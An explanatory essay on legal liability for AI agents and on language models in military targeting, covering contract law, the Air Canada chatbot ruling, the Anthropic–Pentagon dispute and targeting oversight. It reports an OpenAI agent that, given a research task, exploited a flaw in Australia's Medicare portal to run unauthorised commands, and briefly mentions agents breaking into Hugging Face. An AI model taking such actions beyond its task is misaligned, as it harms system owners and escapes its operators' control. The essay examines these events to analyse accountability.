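American contract law covered software that acts alone long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of initiating an action or responding to messages without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. If the cloud agent bought a year of storage from a supplier whose software accepted the order, the company could owe the money even if nobody at either firm knew about the purchase.

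The Act's drafters regarded the program as a tool of whoever uses it. Their official comments also said that AI might one day let electronic agents act autonomously as well as automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened. The Act therefore binds the company without requiring a finding that anyone there decided to buy storage. The company did choose to use software that could place orders, but that choice justifies the result less well the further the purchase is from anything the manager had in mind. An individual who makes a typing error when ordering from another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel under the Act, but a company whose own agent misunderstands an instruction would mostly have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

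In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect advice from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, calling it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

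The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only provided information, but the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that acts. The tribunal did not look for an employee who had decided to give Moffatt the wrong advice, and presumably there was none. Farrar describes a similar case in New York, where a city chatbot wrongly told business owners they could take a share of workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that answer.

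California has put part of this approach into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. If the software company's customers sued over their lost records, the company could not defend itself by blaming the agent. If the customers also sued the agent's developer, the developer could argue that the company should never have let an agent delete its only backup. The court would then compare the choices that people at the company and the developer made.

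### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on June 19.

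OpenAI says the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* refers to "health care records", but SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the portal as holding non-sensitive statistics.

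The task specified the information to find but not a system to enter. The agent chose the source and, when the ordinary route did not provide that information, chose to exploit a flaw. The decision point was the moment it sent the first unauthorised instruction, because nobody was in a position to intervene. Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later and took another 30 days to notify the government. The notice went to a public inbox for security tip-offs, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours.

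OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). This may well be true, and it could matter greatly in a criminal case. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the article, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intent or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

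Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' complaints about inadequate monitoring of tests, made months before another group of the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Such complaints could help show that managers knew of a risk, but tolerating poor monitoring would still be far from intending an intrusion into a government server.

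### Whether someone must have decided

One view is that existing law is adequate because a person or company is always legally responsible for what software does. The contract rules, the Air Canada ruling and AB 316 all support this view. People injured by an agent mainly need compensation from someone able to pay it, and they should not have to prove who chose what in a chain of 300 steps. Courts have long made employers pay for employees' mistakes without finding that the employer decided anything.

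Weinstock and two colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center propose a deliberate version of this view, modelled on medieval English law about dogs. They would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can be held accountable for them, as Farrar explains. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a high-risk system under an owner's control is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Systems with no accountable owner are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. The comparison is helpful because nobody thinks a dog's owner decided that it should bite. The cloud agent would be a Pomeranian if it could only read files, and closer to a pit bull if it could delete them.

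Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems premature, since everyone knows whose agents broke in. They seem more like a dangerous dog that escapes from its owner's garden, for which the owner normally remains responsible.

The opposing view is that these rules assign liability without finding any human decision. In *Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute essay, Cory Alpert argues that agents can commit hostile acts that no human decided on, which makes it dangerous for governments to interpret an intrusion as a political choice. Alpert is right that nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to enter an Australian government server. But people there did take a risk when they decided to run an agent with fewer safeguards than usual, let it reach the internet, and monitor it so loosely that the breach took 54 days to surface. Similarly, the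 manager in the cloud example did not decide to destroy the backup, but somebody decided to let an agent delete storage based on a rule it had invented.

The distinction matters most in criminal law, where an offence may require intent towards a particular act. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) warns that existing US law may not clearly address break-ins by agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing such conduct is hard to prosecute because cybercrime law depends on human intent.

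*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to the article, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and had not taken reasonable precautions. The test for developers is better because it concerns a decision that people actually make, and a prosecutor could prove it from test results and budgets. The test for operators could easily miss a company that avoided finding out what its agents might do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation is at odds with much of his party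 and the White House, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

A separate proposal by Senator Mark Warner would create a federal registry of trusted agents and have agents operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary must act in the interests of the person it serves. That duty might have helped the manager, but the agent at the gym was already acting on its user's behalf when it harmed a stranger.

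The first view is mostly right about compensation, which a court can usually award without identifying the decision, but it is a weaker guide to prevention. If the software company blames the manager for clicking "approve" 12 times, it will probably tell managers to be more careful, and the next agent will apply the same rule to the next backup. The company can avoid this by reading the log, finding where the agent defined "unused", and requiring a person to approve such definitions before any deletion starts. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, could not investigate this way because OpenAI held most of the evidence. Stone therefore argues that companies should have a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

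## Language models in military planning and targeting

The manager in the cloud example approved a list that an agent had drawn up using its own rule. A commander can be in much the same position when a language model helps find targets. Armed forces use these models mainly before anyone fires, to summarise intelligence, propose targets and draft "courses of action", the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly apply to these uses.

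### Eighty sites

Suppose a language model reviews intelligence on 4,000 buildings and other sites in an enemy province and nominates 80 of them for attack. An analyst removes 20, and a commander approves the other 60. Crews load the coordinates of those 60 sites into guided munitions, and each munition flies to its assigned coordinates and explodes.

| Step | Sites left | Time per site | What people see |
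|---|---|---|---|
| Model nominates sites | 80 of 4,000 | Under a second | Nothing about the other 3,920 |
| Analyst trims the list | 60 | Three minutes | An image and a summary of each of the 80 |
| Commander approves it | 60 | 30 seconds | A map and a list |
| Crew launches a munition | 1 | A few minutes | A coordinate |

Every munition is semi-autonomous under the directive because it attacks only a target that a person has approved. Each has less freedom than the AMRAAM, which must find its target aircraft again after launch. But the model ruled out 3,920 of the 3,940 sites that nobody attacked.

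That figure overstates the model's role, since most of those sites were presumably homes and shops that any analyst would have dismissed at once. A better test would be to have a second team choose its own 80 sites from the same intelligence. If 75 sites matched, the model mostly saved time, but if only 40 did, it made many of the choices. In that case the analyst was badly placed to correct it, because someone who only removes sites from a list will not find the ones that are missing.

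Under the directive's glossary, the model comes close to selecting targets. The 2023 definition of target selection is identification "for engagement", which fits nominating a site for attack. The older definition used the word "determination", which would suggest that the commander selects the target. But the directive uses the term only to classify weapons. It requires an operator to have selected the target, and defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. Read strictly, that means the crew, who know only a coordinate.

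On either reading, a commander approves the model's list before it goes to the munitions. Even if that approval takes only 30 seconds, the munitions remain semi-autonomous and the directive does not require senior officials to review the model. If the army sent the list straight to the munitions, the combined system would select and engage targets without further intervention and would probably count as autonomous.

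The SCHUFA judgment applied a different test under EU data-protection law. It treated a credit score as itself the decision because lenders nearly always followed it. That law does not govern air strikes, but by the same reasoning, the model's nominations would count as the targeting decisions if staff approved almost all of them.

A model that only writes summaries can influence a strike decision as much as one that proposes targets. Suppose a 40-page file on a warehouse contains one line about families sheltering there at night. If the summary omits that line, an analyst who reads only the summary may approve a strike on the warehouse.

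### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that included Anthropic's language model Claude. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Citing the *Washington Post*, it adds that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of coordinates and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder may have confused the number of targets hit with the number the software proposed.

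Air Force Times describes Claude as ranking targets "semi-autonomously". The directive uses the term differently, applying it to weapons, and its definition does not cover how a target reached the list.

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the number of AI users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold, and that the department had cut the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. Stanley described the tools as amplifying human judgment.

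A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent on each, because many people work at once and staffs prepare some targets long before a war. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, could not say whether a person always approves strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, and added that he was not looking for that level of detail.

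### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Common Dreams gives a death toll of at least 175, mostly children. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

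According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the agency's target record was years out of date. It still labelled the building as part of the base, but between 2013 and 2016 the building had been fenced off, three public entrances had been opened and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. Open-source satellite images showed its civilian use by February 2026. The officers reportedly did not check the record against current images or intelligence.

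Later reports are less certain because they rely on leaks about unpublished findings. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and that the military's computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

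This does not show that AI chose the school. In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Democratic lawmakers asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, but their questions are not evidence that Maven did so. The reported errors could all have happened with a paper list. Maven may still have passed on the bad record or ranked it highly, since software that works from a database repeats its mistakes unless it checks the data against another source. Better software might also have prevented the strike by connecting the analyst's note to the target file.

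If the preliminary findings are right, the missile flew where officers had sent it, so testing it would have revealed no fault. Someone had selected the target, so the directive's categories do not identify the problem either. The old label had much the same effect as the word "hostile" at the guard post, because people relied on it without looking at the building themselves.

Congress returned to the subject at a hearing on September 16, where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

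### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While American forces were using Claude in Iran, its developer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also built safeguards against these uses into the model.

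On January 9, a Pentagon memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language.

Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The statement accepts that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and allows that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" one day. But it argues that current AI systems are too unreliable to power them and cannot exercise the judgment of professional troops. On surveillance, it argues that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of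 anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits at all. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, it said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". A reasonable argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder how a supplier interprets its contract.

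Anthropic replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. That distinction works while the parties draft a contract, but it is harder to maintain once someone must decide whether a particular operation is covered. According to the court, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, but the Pentagon said the episode made it doubt whether the software would keep working.

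As soon as the deadline arrived, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude its products from defence work. The formal determination followed on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The attack on Iran began the day after Trump's order, so the military was apparently using Claude to help choose targets just after the president banned it. In June, Trump's memorandum on AI and national security also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

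### What "fully autonomous" meant

In Amodei's statement, a weapon is fully autonomous if it chooses and attacks targets with humans "out of the loop entirely". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system is broader and includes weapons under human supervision.

The Pentagon's directive has no "fully autonomous" category and allows autonomous weapons, subject to senior review. The department did not need to define "fully autonomous" in the negotiations, because under "any lawful use" the only test is whether a use is legal. Trump told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). The president and Anthropic could therefore agree that a machine should not decide to kill but disagree about whether a contract may prohibit it.

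| Use of a language model | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's exception, as Amodei defined it |
|---|---|---|
| It nominates 80 sites and people approve 60 | Munitions are semi-autonomous, and the model is probably outside the directive | Does not apply |
| It controls a gun that fires after ten seconds unless a soldier cancels | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the soldier can stop it in time | Unclear, since a soldier is still on the loop |
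| It sends drones to find and attack tanks with nobody watching | Autonomous, and allowed after senior review | Applies |

Neither side's definition covers the most important use of Claude in Iran. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the work Claude already did for the military, and defends only the two exceptions. The contract's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is looser than the statement's definition and could perhaps cover more than weapons, but it would be a poor description of a process in which people approve each target.

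### The litigation

Anthropic challenged the "supply chain risk" label under two laws, with opposite results so far. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside a designation under one procurement law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

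On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's action in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It relied on a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The court also found that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the statute applies regardless of motive.

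Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious acts, so she thought it should cover only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions. This seems the better reading of the list, although the majority's worry about dependence on a supplier is real.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request appears to have still been pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed pro-executive rulings.

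The majority's reasoning about training implies that, whether or not Claude refuses a task, the choice that mattered may be one that Anthropic's engineers made months earlier. For example, training could make a model more or less likely to nominate a site with an old record, and a commander would find this much harder to notice than a refusal.

### Agentic warfare and cyber operations

Some suppliers want language models to do more than propose targets. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond collecting and comparing information to "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". As Tan describes the idea in Just Security, agents would work alongside people and offer commanders courses of action.

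Tan finds that the directive, which classifies weapons by whether they select and engage targets, does not clearly cover this. Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river. An agent simulates dozens of plans and presents three, and the commander chooses the second, which destroys two bridges. The agent then assigns drones to the bridges and schedules their flights. Under the directive, each drone is semi-autonomous because the commander approved both bridges as targets. But the commander never saw the plans that the agent discarded, one of which might have blocked a road without killing anyone.

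Whether the agent is a planning tool or part of a weapon depends on what the vendors mean by "execute". If it means sending schedules to crews, the agent is a planning tool. If the agent can switch from a bridge to another target when the weather changes and launch the drones without human approval, the agent and the drones together look like an autonomous weapon system. Tan warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so officials would have to examine what the software can send to a weapon and who can stop it.

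Cyber agents are easier to classify, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. Suppose an agent has orders to disrupt an air-defence network. It chooses a server, finds a flaw in it and shuts it down, which also cuts off a hospital's telephones. The agent selected and attacked a target by itself, but the directive's senior review does not apply. The review would normally apply to an autonomous drone that chose and bombed the same server. The exclusion does not make the agent lawful, since the law of war can still apply to a cyberattack in an armed conflict. But the Pentagon's most detailed rules on autonomy leave out an area where agents can already act without a vehicle or a warhead. Amodei lists cyber operations among Claude's existing military uses.

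### The GAO's findings

A 2021 Pentagon memo, which applies to AI more widely, sets out six tenets for responsible AI that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of these guidelines, published on October 14 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

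The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

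The sample covered only ten of more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage, so the results do not show how often the department neglects its guidelines. An official who reports a risk may also be doing the job well. The staffing figures are more worrying. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people, but the division had filled only three of those positions by February 2026. The department agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address understaffing and clarify who oversees this work, but had not acted on them by October 22.

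The tenets can cover a planning tool that the directive does not, but they are weaker. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

### Commanders or the whole chain

Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, argues in the joint article with Nguyen that humans should remain responsible and accountable when militaries use AI. On this view, a list from a language model is like a list from a junior analyst, and the commander who acts on it is responsible for the result. The law of war already requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) accordingly treats the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, whether or not AI was involved.

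This approach spares officials from having to decide which programs count as AI or which step was the selection. But as Horowitz acknowledges, accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Accountability also comes mostly after the strike. A commander who has 30 seconds to review each site can accept responsibility for the list even if that is too little time to find the school on it.

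Others want rules for the whole targeting chain. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would also subject intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". This second requirement is fairly weak because oversight alone would satisfy it.

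Verification against a non-AI source would do more, since it gives the commander information that the model did not produce. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's record on Minab was presumably such a source, and checking the target against it would have reinforced the mistake. Whether the second source is recent and independent of the first matters more than whether it is non-AI.

Supporters of legislation also doubt that a directive is enough. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), notes that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress's approval.

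The case for covering the whole chain is stronger for testing than for responsibility. The Pentagon would not field a missile without knowing how often it misses, and it should likewise know how often a model nominates a school as a target. Congress could require such testing for any software that nominates or ranks specific targets for attack, regardless of who approves them. Testers could plant civilian buildings with outdated military labels among real targets, then count how many the model nominates and how many of those the staff remove. This requirement would be narrower than the CSIS proposal, but it would miss some influential software, such as a model that only summarises files but omits the families in the warehouse.
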